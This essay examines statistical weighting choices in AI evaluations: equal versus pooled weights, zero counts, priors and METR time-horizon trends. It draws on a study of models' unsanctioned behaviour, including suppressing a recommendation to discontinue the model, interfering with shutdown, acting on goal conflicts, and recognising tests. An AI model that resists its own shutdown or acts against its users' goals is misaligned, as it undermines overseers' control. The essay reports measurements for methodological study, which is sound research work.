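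Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), 29.5% of pairs of models ranked in a different order on science questions than on art and sports questions, so a benchmark's mix of subjects can determine which model scores higher.

### Equal models and square-root weights

When Järviniemi and colleagues fitted one regression to data from several models, they re-weighted the data so that each model counted equally. They also gave each environment a weight of 1/√m, where m is the number of environments that share its basic scenario. The weight was 1 for an environment with no variants, 0.71 for each of a pair and 0.58 for each of three. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, uses a similar rule for related tasks.

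Three variants should each have a weight of 1 if they are as different as unrelated scenarios, and a third if they are copies of one scenario. The square root is a compromise that gives each a weight of 1/√3, so together they count as 1.73 scenarios. It would be the best choice if results in the m variants had a correlation of ρ = 1/(√m + 1), which is 0.37 for three variants and 0.41 for two. This formula follows from setting the effective number of independent variants, m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), equal to √m.

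The actual correlations vary. The three message-sorting environments give nearly the same rates, never more than five points apart for any model, so together they provide little more information about rates than one would. The two security-monitoring environments have a correlation of only about 0.1 across the 23 models. GPT-4o, for instance, had a rate of 1% in one and 92% in the other. For raw rates, square-root weights therefore count the first group too heavily and the second too lightly. However, the researchers used the weights for the factors' effects, which could have different correlations.

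Re-weighting also changes how much data a model appears to have. The researchers kept the total weight equal to the total number of samples, so in a regression on the six most capable models, each model counted as 18,789 samples. GPT-5 actually had 7,557 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 33,217. Each GPT-5 sample therefore counted about 2.5 times, which makes GPT-5's results look more precise than they are.

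Järviniemi and colleagues call the re-weighting "somewhat unprincipled", but they preferred it to letting the number of samples from each pair affect the results. In a footnote, they outline a hierarchical alternative in which each model would have a typical sensitivity to each factor, and its sensitivity in a particular environment would vary around that value. A huge sample from one environment would then count as a single precise observation of the model's typical sensitivity, while an environment with a very uncertain estimate would barely change the result. Random-effects weighting treats studies in the same way.

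They didn't use this method because it would have needed many more environments to give narrow intervals. Goal conflict, for example, varied in only nine environments, which came from four basic scenarios. Four scenarios give very little information about how much an effect varies between scenarios, just as five models were too few to estimate τ² precisely in the constructed example. More samples from the same environments wouldn't have helped. The researchers thought the main obstacle to adding environments was the difficulty of fitting all 12 factors into each one, and *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a post by a team member, also says that building environments was laborious.

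A simpler example shows how a hierarchical statistical model handles uneven samples. Luettgau and colleagues, who developed HiBayES, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions, where its accuracy was 47%, and 6,768 reasoning questions, where it was 84%. Pooling all the questions gives about 78%, close to the reasoning score because most of the questions tested reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance was instead midway between the two scores.

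Averaging the two subject scores would have given almost the same estimate. Luettgau and colleagues argue that the advantage of the hierarchical version is its uncertainty interval, which covers the range between the subjects. But two subjects can't show how much accuracy varies between subjects, so the interval's width depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions. Their prior for the standard deviation between subjects favoured values below about 0.2 on the log-odds scale, while coding and reasoning were 1.8 apart. A wider prior would probably have given a wider interval.

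### Raw rates by capability

To look for trends, Järviniemi and colleagues sorted the models into four capability groups, using METR's measurements where available and otherwise judging by release date and similar models from the same developer. The first group has five models and the others have six. Averaging the published counts in three ways gives these rates of unsanctioned behaviour:

| Capability group | Sample pooling | Equal models and environments | Equal models, square-root weights |
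|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least capable) | 21.9% | 18.0% | 20.4% |
| 2 | 32.0% | 24.4% | 23.7% |
| 3 | 20.0% | 16.8% | 17.3% |
| 4 (most capable) | 9.8% | 7.5% | 7.4% |

The weights that reversed the order of two models barely change the order of the groups. The second group always has the highest rate and the fourth the lowest, but the first and third are so close that the gap between them depends on the weights. Averaging over five or six models evens out some of the differences in how the samples were spread.

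The peak in the second group still depends on two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a preview and the final release, with equal-weight averages of 40.0% and 40.6%. Without them, the group's average falls from 24.4% to 16.5%, below the first group's. Equal weighting prevents a model from counting more because it has more samples, but it still counts nearly the same model twice.

The fourth group's low rate is more robust. Opus 4.1 has the highest rate in the group, at 23.6%, and the other five models range from 1.8% to 9.4%. The first group's average is 10.5 points higher than the fourth's, about 2.8 standard errors if the models are independent. That standard error reflects differences between models, whose rates have a standard deviation of about nine points within groups. Sampling errors are at most 0.3 points, so having eight times as many samples is not a statistical reason to give a model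 extra weight.

This doesn't show that capability makes models behave better, because the groups also differ by developer. All the Meta models are in the first group and all the Google models are in the second, while the fourth contains only Anthropic and OpenAI models. Some of the newest models also recognised the tests. In 30% of the transcripts that the researchers checked, Claude Opus 4.5 expressed a belief or suspicion that it was being tested. They couldn't tell from their data whether this changed its behaviour.

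### Why the study relies on relative effects

Järviniemi and colleagues base their conclusions on how much each factor changes the behaviour, because they consider raw rates a poor guide to what causes it. A model that often interferes with a shutdown procedure may be protecting itself, or it may interfere with many kinds of procedure. Comparing the model's behaviour in the same environment with and without a threat to it helps distinguish these explanations.

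Raw rates also depend on the mix of conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed unsanctioned behaviour in 53% of samples from an environment in which a user asks it to send an email opposing the purchase of some computer chips. It almost never did so without a goal conflict, and the researchers included a conflict in 75% of samples, so the rate with a conflict must have been about 71%. If they had included a conflict in half of the samples, the overall rate would have been about 35%. They note that there is no natural mix, and that they favoured conditions they expected to raise the rate.

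Relative effects are much less vulnerable to Simpson's paradox here. Goal conflicts were assigned at random within each pair of model and environment, so samples with and without one came from almost the same mix of pairs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such balance rules out a reversal. However, the study uses odds ratios, which combining the pairs can still distort despite this balance.

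Suppose a factor doubles the odds in two environments, raising the rate from 10% to 18.2% in one and from 90% to 94.7% in the other. With equal numbers of samples, the pooled rate rises from 50% to 56.5%, an odds ratio of only 1.3. Pooling understates the effect even though the design is balanced. The researchers avoided this problem by giving every pair its own baseline.

Weights still matter if a factor's effect differs between pairs, because the regression estimates one effect for all pairs. Pairs with rates near 50% give the most information per unit of weight, and pairs with no cases give almost none, whatever their weight.

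### A trend that depends on one environment

The study's main comparison measures how much the strategic and non-strategic factors each improve the regression's fit. To get the strategic share, the researchers average the improvements from adding the strategic factors first and from adding them last, then divide by the improvement from all 12 factors. The strategic share was slightly over half on average, and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. It showed no clear trend with capability. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study, notes that other factors might have produced a different split.

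Two individual factors did appear to follow a trend. The first was goal conflict, which had a larger effect on more capable models. The effect was largest for Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and much of it came from the chip-purchase environment. When the humans' goals conflicted with the model's, these models often asked the user to clarify instead of sending the email. The researchers counted this as unsanctioned because the decision was urgent and the user was busy, but they acknowledge that checking first may have been well intentioned.

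When Järviniemi and colleagues repeated the analysis without the four ambiguous environments, the effects of goal conflict and goal instructions became much smaller in the two most capable groups and stayed about the same in the other two. Two of the four environments never varied goal conflict, so only the chip purchase and the fake Department of Justice request could have caused the change in its effect. The researchers attribute that change mainly to the chip purchase.

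The chip-purchase scenario had so much influence partly because of its weight. It has no variants, so it had a full weight of 1, while the message-sorting environments had 0.58 each. The Claude 4.5 models also had moderate rates in this scenario, while many of their other rates were near zero. Multiplying each environment's weight by p(1 − p) gives a rough measure of its information. By this measure, the chip-purchase scenario supplied about half of the evidence on goal conflict for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and almost four fifths for Opus 4.5.

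The evidence that models are becoming more sensitive to goal conflict is therefore weak. Several recent models from one developer reacted strongly in one ambiguous situation. This may be a real change in behaviour, but it is a narrow basis for a claim about capability. A hierarchical statistical model would have let the effect differ between environments and given a wider interval.

The second apparent trend concerned filler, meaning content that has nothing to do with the opportunity to misbehave. More filler increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models and reduced it in Meta's. It had almost no effect on Google's models and mixed effects on OpenAI's. Three of the five least capable models are Meta's and seven of the 12 most capable are Anthropic's, so a difference between developers can look like a trend with capability. The researchers prefer to explain the pattern by developer.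 No weighting scheme could test that explanation properly, because the study has no weak Google models or strong Meta models to compare.

### What adaptive sampling gains

Uneven sampling can make an estimate more precise if the analysis takes it into account. Suppose a model's true rates are 50% in one environment and 1% in another, and a researcher with a budget of 2,000 samples wants the equal-weight average, 25.5%. An even split gives a standard error of 0.81 points. The best split is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the true rate in each environment. It puts 1,668 samples in the first environment and 332 in the second, which reduces the standard error to 0.67 points. An even split would need about 2,900 samples to match that. But if the researcher then pools the 2,000 samples, the expected result is 41.9%, far from the 25.5% the researcher wants.

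In practice, the researcher doesn't know the rates beforehand and has to learn them while testing. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) choose each test prompt by calculating which one should most reduce the uncertainty of the final score. This score is the number of prompts on which a model's chance of some behaviour exceeds a threshold. Their method needed 43–44% fewer responses than even sampling on two tests of AI agents and over 50% fewer on a test of conversational preferences. It saved few responses on a set of harmful requests, because the model responded to nearly all of them in the same way and no prompt was much more informative than another.

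### When adaptive sampling biases the rates themselves

Equal weighting corrects the mix of environments but not the rates being averaged, which adaptive sampling can also bias. Suppose many models all have a true rate of 50%. A researcher takes one sample from each, then a second only from those that showed the behaviour. Half the models end with a rate of 0%, a quarter with 50% and a quarter with 100%, so their equal-weight average is 37.5%.

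The bias is downward because the researcher rechecks only the high results. Another sample tends to lower a rate that was high by chance, but a model that scored 0% by chance isn't rechecked, so its rate stays too low. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) describes the same asymmetry in algorithms that sample more from whichever option looks best.

If the researcher instead takes a second sample only from the models that did not show the behaviour, the average is 62.5%. This is like stopping as soon as a problem appears. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves more generally that sampling more from options with high results biases their averages downward, while stopping after a high result, or choosing an option to report because it looks high, biases them upward.

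Sample pooling gives the correct 50% in both examples. The researcher collects an average of three samples for every two models, and half of all samples show the behaviour. Pooling is better than equal weighting if all the models share one true rate and each model's results determine its number of samples. If their true rates differ, pooling gives too much weight to the models that get more samples under the rule.

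A short formula gives the size of the bias in a single rate. If each decision to continue depends only on earlier results, the expected number of cases equals the true rate times the expected n, and rearranging gives

bias = −Cov(n, observed rate) / average n

If high observed rates lead to larger samples, the covariance is positive and the bias is negative. The formula also implies that the bias is at most, in size, the standard deviation of the observed rate times the relative variation in n, both taken over imagined repetitions of the study. If the observed rate typically varies by one percentage point and n by half its average, the bias is at most half a point. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) derives more exact results for some widely used algorithms.

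This bias is unlikely to explain the reversals in the study by Järviniemi and colleagues, because most of their pairs have hundreds or thousands of samples and the bias shrinks as the rates become more precise. The uneven mix of environments, however, has the same effect on a pooled rate no matter how many samples the researchers collect.

The usual confidence intervals assume that the researcher fixed the number of samples in advance. Kher and colleagues point out that Bayesian intervals remain valid when that number depends on earlier results, if the statistical model is right and uses all the data that guided the sampling. Pilditch adds that the test questions must come in random order and be interchangeable within each group. If the easy questions come first, stopping early makes the AI model look more capable than it is. The validation of his stopping software checked for such problems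 by completing every planned trial and comparing the full result with the one at the stopping point. The largest difference in the nine settings was 2.2 percentage points.

A researcher can also choose samples at random with known but unequal probabilities, then weight each result by the inverse of its probability. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends sampling with known probabilities for AI evaluation. In its example, chatbot responses that users had rejected were more likely to be sampled, so the unweighted estimate of average user satisfaction was biased. A larger sample drawn the same way would only have made the wrong estimate look more certain.

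## Behaviour that many models never show: weighting when counts are zero

In many of the model-environment pairs that Järviniemi and colleagues tested, unsanctioned behaviour never appeared. These zero counts are awkward for inverse-variance weighting, which would give them infinite weight.

In PP-threat, for example, the message-sorting environment, an assistant can suppress a recommendation that it be discontinued. Nine of the 23 models never did this, in 140 to 1,095 samples each. The table shows how three schemes divide the weight. For inverse-variance weighting, the calculation adds half a case and half a non-case to each zero count, so 0/140 becomes 0.5/141.

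| Models | Samples per model | Rate | Equal weighting | Sample pooling | Inverse-variance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine with no cases | 140–1,095 | 0% | 39% | 14% | 73% |
| Five with rare cases | 786–2,904 | 0.1–0.5% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Nine others | 1,086–4,207 | 2–25% | 39% | 63% | 5% |
| **Average rate** | | | **4.9%** | **5.6%** | **0.3%** |

Equal weighting and sample pooling give similar averages. Pooling's is slightly higher because the researchers took more samples where they expected to learn more. Models with cases had about 2,400 samples on average, compared with about 620 for models without cases. Inverse-variance weighting gives an average less than a tenth as large.

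### Why the average collapses

The inverse-variance weight is n/(p(1 − p)), so it grows as the estimated rate falls. Claude 3.5 Haiku and the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro have 1,095 samples each. Gemini suppressed the message in 237 of them and Haiku in none, so Haiku gets about 370 times Gemini's weight. *Cardiovascular Events After Chimeric Antigen Receptor T-Cell Therapy*, a meta-analysis of side effects from a cancer treatment, warns that studies with rates near 0% or 100% can get inappropriately large weights for this reason.

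Part of the difference in variance is real, because a measured rate varies less between rounds of testing when the true rate is 0.1% than when it is 20%. But this only means that we know Haiku's rate more precisely, and it is not evidence about Gemini's. The rest of the difference is an error, because a model that shows too few cases by chance gets both an estimate that is too low and a larger weight.

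Random-effects weighting mostly corrects the average but leaves its standard error too small. The method-of-moments estimate of τ for these data is only 1.5 percentage points, because it uses the same inverse-variance weights and so mostly reflects differences among models with rates near zero. The observed rates have a standard deviation of 8.0 points, almost none of it from sampling noise. With τ at 1.5 points, the pooled rate is 3.9% and its standard error is 0.3 points. If the 23 models are a sample from a wider population, a standard error of about 1.7 points is more realistic.

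### Adding half a case

Statisticians call the added half-case a continuity correction. *Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency*, a study of medical trials, describes 0.5 as the most common choice. Its most extreme example is a set of trials of heparin for preventing blood clots in the lungs, where a significant benefit disappeared when the analysts included the trials with no events and used a different correction.

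The PP-threat average is also very sensitive to this choice. With inverse-variance weights, adding 0.5 cases gives 0.34%, adding 0.1 gives 0.09% and adding 0.01 gives 0.009%. A smaller correction makes the zeros look both lower and more precise, so an analyst can make the average as small as they like. The 0.34% figure matches the median model's rate only by coincidence.

*Persistent left ventricular systolic dysfunction at ≥6 months after SARS-CoV-2–associated MIS-C*, a meta-analysis of lasting heart problems in children after Covid-19, has a similar problem because seven of its ten cohorts had no events. Its main analysis uses a binomial mixed model, which needs no correction, and it compares the same three corrections as a sensitivity check.

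Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025) make a similar adjustment in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*. They rank a new AI model by comparing its answers with those of six reference models, each of which answered every question ten times. When a reference model got a question right in none or all of the ten attempts, they replaced its success rate with 1% or 99%. This avoids dividing by zero, but a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate well above 1%.

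### Log-odds reverse the problem

Analysts often convert rates to log-odds before pooling them. If k is the number of cases, the sampling variance of the log-odds is

1/k + 1/(n − k)

and the weight is its inverse, np(1 − p). The weight now grows with the number of cases. With half a case added to the zeros, Gemini gets about 370 times Haiku's weight instead of the other way round. The nine models with no cases share only 0.2% of the weight, and the average rises to 10.7%.

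*Arcsine‐based transformations for meta‐analysis of proportions* (Lin and Xu, 2020) explains that the log-odds and its estimated variance are correlated because both depend on k, which can bias the pooled result substantially, especially when samples are small. The paper compares log-odds with the arcsine transformation, arcsin(√p), whose variance is approximately 1/(4n) whatever the rate. The arcsine transformation needs no continuity correction, and its inverse-variance weights are proportional to n.

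The next table gives the PP-threat average on each scale, converted back to a rate.

| Scale used for averaging | Equal weighting | Inverse-variance weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Rates | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Arcsine | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| Log-odds | 0.8% | 10.7% |

The choice of scale changes the average even when all models have equal weight. Averaging the rates gives 4.9%, which is how often the behaviour would occur if every model handled the same number of runs. Averaging log-odds gives 0.8%, which is closer to the rate of a typical model and is much lower because a few models account for most of the cases. The 0.8% also depends on the half-case correction, and falls to 0.4% with a correction of 0.1 and 0.2% with 0.01.

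### The Freeman–Tukey transformation and uneven samples

The Freeman–Tukey transformation averages two arcsines:

y = ½ [arcsin √(k/(n + 1)) + arcsin √((k + 1)/(n + 1))]

Its variance is approximately 1/(4n + 2) and is usually steadier at low counts than that of the plain arcsine. The method is popular in medicine for this reason, and *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (2025) uses it for sentiment analysis tests, in which some accuracies were close to 100%.

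Converting the pooled result back to a rate is difficult because it requires a single value of n. Analysts usually take the harmonic mean of the sample sizes, which small samples pull down strongly. *Seriously misleading results using inverse of Freeman‐Tukey double arcsine transformation in meta‐analysis* (Schwarzer, Chemaitelly and colleagues, 2019) reports an example from five studies of hepatitis C in Nepal. The studies had between 29 and more than 200,000 participants, and the harmonic mean was 85. The pooled rate and its confidence interval both came out as exactly zero, although the studies had found infections. The plain arcsine transformation gave 1.94 infections per 1,000 people.

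Using a different n changes the estimate. In the random-effects analysis, the geometric mean of the sample sizes gave 1.59 per 1,000 and the arithmetic mean gave 1.96. Schwarzer and colleagues point out that it is unclear which estimate to trust.

Röver and Friede (2022), in *Double arcsine transform not appropriate for meta-analysis*, trace the fault to the transformation itself. In one example, it turns 32 cases among 16,557 people (0.193%) into 0.0443 and 1 case among 676 (0.148%) into 0.0464, so the lower rate gets the higher value. When four studies with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 participants all find exactly 10%, the method can produce a confidence interval that excludes 10%. Others had defended the method and suggested better ways of converting back, but Röver and Friede reply that these can only hide the problem, because after transformation, rates from samples of different sizes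 are not on a common scale.

The PP-threat sample sizes are too similar for the method to fail in this way. The largest is 30 times the smallest, their harmonic mean is 769, and the Freeman–Tukey average is 3.6%, the same as with the plain arcsine. The method would be riskier on a data set that combined a few expensive models sampled 20 times each with cheap ones sampled 50,000 times each.

### Modelling the counts directly

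A binomial mixed model avoids these transformations of the data. It treats each count as the result of n independent trials with a true rate pᵢ, and lets that rate vary between models:

kᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, pᵢ)

log-odds of pᵢ = μ + uᵢ, where uᵢ ~ Normal(0, τ²)

A zero count causes no difficulty for the statistical model, because the model does not use the log-odds of an observed rate. If the true rate is p, the probability of no cases in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 140, this is 87% at a true rate of 0.1%, 24% at 1% and less than 0.1% at 5%. A zero count therefore rules out high rates but hardly distinguishes between very low ones, and the fit takes this into account.

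Schwarzer and colleagues recommend this approach, as do Lin and Xu. In the Nepal data, a random-effects analysis of log-odds gave 4.27 infections per 1,000 people (interval 1.29–14.01), while the binomial mixed model gave 1.95 (1.78–2.14). The two smallest studies had one infection each among fewer than 50 people. The log-odds analysis treated their high rates as more precise than they were, which inflated its estimate of the variance between studies. The mixed model estimated that variance as zero, but five studies are too few to rule out real differences, so its interval is probably too narrow.

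Lin and Xu warn that the fitting algorithm may fail with fewer than about ten studies or ten events. The method also produces no list of study weights, which Schwarzer and colleagues consider a minor drawback. For AI models, it matters more that converting μ back to a rate gives the rate of the median model, not the average rate. To get the average, an analyst has to average pᵢ over the fitted distribution. The result can be much higher than the median when most models are near zero and a few are at 20%.

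### A beta-binomial example

The beta-binomial model replaces the normal distribution of log-odds with a beta distribution of the rates themselves. A beta distribution lies between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b), and a + b measures how much information it contains, in units of samples. After k cases in n samples, the updated estimate for a model is

(a + k)/(a + b + n)

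This is partial pooling for counts. The distribution of rates across models serves as the prior.

The simplest way to find a and b is to match the mean m and variance s² of the observed rates. For PP-threat, m is 0.0487 and s² is 0.00647, so

a + b = m(1 − m)/s² − 1 ≈ 6.2

a = 6.2 × 0.0487 ≈ 0.30, and b ≈ 5.9

The prior therefore counts as about six samples. The next table applies it to three models with no cases: o1 (140 samples), Claude 3.5 Haiku (1,095) and an imaginary model (10). The last column uses the rule of three, which approximates the highest rate compatible with zero cases as 3/n. This comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 5% and solving for p.

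| Result | Beta-binomial estimate | 95% upper bound with the prior | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 1.9% | 8.4% | 30% |
| 0 of 140 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| 0 of 1,095 | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.27% |

The shortcut slightly overstates the bound for very small samples (the exact bound for 0 of 10 is 26%). The bounds with the prior are lower because most of the other models had low rates. If o1 resembles the other models, 0.2% is a reasonable estimate of its rate. A reader who doubts this can use the 2.1% bound, which relies only on o1's own samples.

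Matching the mean and variance doesn't fit these data especially well. With the actual sample sizes, the resulting Beta(0.30, 5.9) predicts that about five models would have no cases, but nine had none. Fitting by maximum likelihood gives roughly Beta(0.19, 3.9), which predicts between seven and eight. This fit has an average rate of 4.6%, and it lowers the estimate for a model with no cases in 10 samples from 1.9% to about 1.4%. The choice of fitting method barely matters for the real models, which all had at least 140 samples.

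The same distribution can predict rare events in longer use. A model with no cases in 140 samples has a 46% chance of at least one case in its next 1,000 runs under the first prior and about a 33% chance under the second, whereas its raw rate of 0% would predict none.

### Small-sample intervals for AI evaluations

The usual 95% interval for a rate, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on a normal approximation. To test it, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0% and 100% and simulated 200 data sets for each one at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. The intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The bootstrap also performed poorly.

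That 92.5% is an average over all possible accuracies, and the problem is far worse for rare behaviour. If a model's true rate is 0.5%, 100 samples will contain no cases about 61% of the time. The normal interval then runs from zero to zero and misses the true rate. Bowyer and colleagues also found zero-width intervals in real results from a 20-question test of tool use.

They recommend two alternatives for independent questions. One is a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), under which every rate is equally likely at the start. The other is the Wilson interval, which contains every rate p that satisfies

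|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error here uses the candidate rate p instead of the observed rate, so it doesn't become zero when the count is zero. With no cases, the interval runs from 0 to 3.84/(n + 3.84), which is 2.7% for 0 of 140. This upper limit is a little higher than the one from the rule of three because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval is also safe, but usually wider than necessary.

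When questions came in clusters, only a Bayesian method that used a beta-binomial distribution for each cluster had the intended coverage at every sample size. The simulated clusters followed the same kind of distribution the method assumes, so this was a favourable test for it.

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) uses a uniform prior to rank models on mathematics problems that each model attempts several times. The paper proves that this gives the same ranking as average accuracy if every model has the same number of attempts. On one competition, HMMT, the ranking needed an average of about 44 attempts per problem to settle into the order found with 80, while rankings by the chance of at least one success in several attempts needed about 70.

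The equivalence with plain averages no longer holds when n differs between models. With a uniform prior, 0 of 10 becomes 1/12, or 8.3%, while 1 of 100 becomes 2/102, or 2.0%. The model with no cases has the higher estimated rate only because the prior has more influence when there are fewer samples.

Learning the prior from the data often works better. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fitted beta distributions, or mixtures of them, to 104 model-benchmark combinations with 80 recorded attempts per task. They used only five attempts per task to predict the results of 60, including how often a model would succeed every time. Using the observed success rates directly implies that a task with no successes in five attempts will never have one.

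| Tasks | Average error with observed rates | Average error with fitted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, first collection | 12.9 points | 4.8 points |
| Competition mathematics, second collection | 14.8 points | 6.6 points |
| Graduate-level science | 13.7 points | 1.4 points |

The science benchmark had 3,600 questions for fitting the distribution, while the mathematics sets had 30 to 53. Direct estimates were more accurate when there were at least as many recorded attempts as attempts being predicted. The fitted distribution is therefore most useful when few attempts have been recorded and the forecast covers many more.

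Prior information cannot make up for every shortage of data. Xiao and colleagues cut their test from 50 questions to as few as 5 and used the reference models to estimate where a new model ranked. The most likely rank had a probability of at least 65% with 20 questions, but below 50% with 10 or fewer.

### When the prior drives the result

The main objection to these methods is that an analyst can get the desired answer by choosing the prior. In an example intended as an argument for prior knowledge, Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, 2024) simulate two models on tasks with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. The models score the same on the two larger tasks, but on the smallest the first model gets 100 questions right and the second gets 115. The second model really is slightly better, but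 a bootstrap interval for the difference in average accuracy includes zero. With a prior worth 4,000 questions per task, the interval excludes zero.

However, the prior puts the first model's accuracy at 50% and the second's at 52.5%, so the conclusion that they differ is already in the prior. The interval would exclude zero even if each model had answered 100 of the 200 questions correctly.

Järviniemi and colleagues excluded six of their 23 models from the comparison of strategic and non-strategic factors because, with limited evidence, the results would "reflect merely our choice of priors".

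Bowyer and colleagues reply that a broad prior has little influence and that analysts can test it. They repeated their simulations with true accuracies concentrated around 17%, 50% or 83%, but kept the uniform prior. The Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples but improved quickly with more data. Their coverage was generally no worse than the normal approximation's.

This reply is weaker when the prior is learned from other models, because the analyst has to decide which models to include. Seven of the nine OpenAI models had no PP-threat cases, while the three Google models had rates from 13% to 25%. If the prior is fitted to the mean and variance of one company's models, a new model with no cases in 10 samples would have an estimated rate of about 0.07% if it came from OpenAI and 16% if it came from Google. A prior fitted to all 23 models gives an estimate of 1.9%.

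More data reduce the disagreement but don't remove it. With no cases in 1,095 samples, the Google prior still gives 0.7%, well above the 0.27% bound from the rule of three. That conflict would be a reason to reject the prior, which comes from only three models, two of which are versions of the same model.

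## Time horizons: a trend fitted to estimates of very uneven precision

Estimates can differ in precision even when the number of samples is nearly the same for every model. METR estimates how long a task each model can complete, then fits a line to those estimates to find how fast that length is growing. It gives each model about the same tasks and a similar number of attempts at each, but the estimates for the most capable models are much less certain than those for earlier models. The fit gives every model equal weight.

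### From task results to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. Task length is the time a human expert needs, which measures the task's difficulty. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

The suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they take people anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that relates success to task length:

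probability of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. METR chooses the h and β that maximize a weighted log-likelihood:

Σ wₖ [Sₖ log pₖ + (1 − Sₖ) log(1 − pₖ)]

For task k, Sₖ is the share of the model's attempts that succeeded and pₖ is the curve's prediction. The weight wₖ is one over the square root of the number of tasks in the same family, similar to the weights that Järviniemi and colleagues gave to related environments. The tasks fall into about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks each. METR reported in a March 2026 note on modelling choices that dropping these weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

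Because Sₖ is a rate, the formula counts a task with four attempts as much as one with eight. Ignoring the number of attempts wastes little information, because repeated attempts at one task tend to have the same outcome. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its true success rate on the mixed third is 50%, going from the usual six or eight attempts per task to an unlimited number would reduce the variance of its average success rate by only 6–8%.

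### What inverse-variance weights would do to the trend

For the trend, METR runs an ordinary regression of log horizon on release date:

log₂(horizon) = a + b × release date

With logarithms to base 2, one unit is one doubling, so the doubling time is 1/b. The regression does not account for how precisely METR measured each horizon, and the precision varies a lot. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the original METR paper's main authors wrote that they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. For earlier models, the interval was typically a factor of two in each direction.

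The next table converts these intervals to doublings and shows how much weight Opus 4.5 would get under different schemes. The standard errors are approximate because the interval for Opus 4.5 is lopsided even on a log scale.

| | Typical earlier model | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Width of 95% interval | 2.0 doublings | 3.5 doublings |
| Standard error | 0.51 doublings | 0.89 doublings |
| Relative weight, equal weighting | 1 | 1 |
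| Relative weight, inverse-variance weighting | 1 | 0.33 |
| Relative weight, random effects with τ = 0.5 doublings | 1 | 0.49 |
| Relative weight, random effects with τ = 1 doubling | 1 | 0.70 |

Opus 4.5 has a wide interval because the suite contains few tasks hard enough to show where the model's success rate drops. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its results that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

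The most recent models therefore have the least precise horizons, and they are at the end of the date range, where a point has the most leverage. Inverse-variance weighting would make the line respond more slowly to a recent acceleration. Suppose a researcher measures one model every six months for four years, and the horizon doubles every eight months for the first two years and every four months after that. An equal-weight line through the nine models gives a doubling time of 5.3 months. If each of the last four models gets a third of the weight of each earlier one, the doubling time rises to 5.7 months.

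Neither figure is close to the current doubling time of four months. The equal-weight line is only slightly better, because it also averages over two periods with different growth rates. To estimate the current pace, a researcher needs to fit the recent models separately or let the slope change over time.

There is evidence of a real acceleration. The long-run trend in METR's data was one doubling every six to seven months, but METR reported that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper appeared in March 2025, or one doubling every 3.5 months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on three measures of capability, though these concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

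The wide intervals affect the trend less than they affect any single horizon, because the horizons cover such a large range. In the METR author's example, the slope hardly changes whether GPT-2, a 2019 model, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds. Those two values differ by 2.6 doublings, while GPT-2 and Opus 4.5 are roughly 13 to 15 doublings apart.

### Models that share tasks also share errors

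Inverse-variance and random-effects weights usually assume that the errors in different estimates are independent. METR's horizon estimates don't meet this assumption because all the models attempt the same tasks. If the suite contains five-hour tasks that are unusually easy for AI, the estimated horizon will be too long for every model near that level.

For two models with sampling variances v₁ and v₂ and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the variance of the difference is

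v₁ + v₂ − 2ρ√(v₁v₂)

With the standard errors in the table, the difference between Opus 4.5 and an earlier model has a standard error of 1.03 doublings if the errors are independent, 0.77 if their correlation ρ is 0.5, and 0.57 if ρ is 0.8. Comparisons between models are therefore more precise than their separate intervals suggest. METR describes this gain in precision as small and warns against reading much into whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

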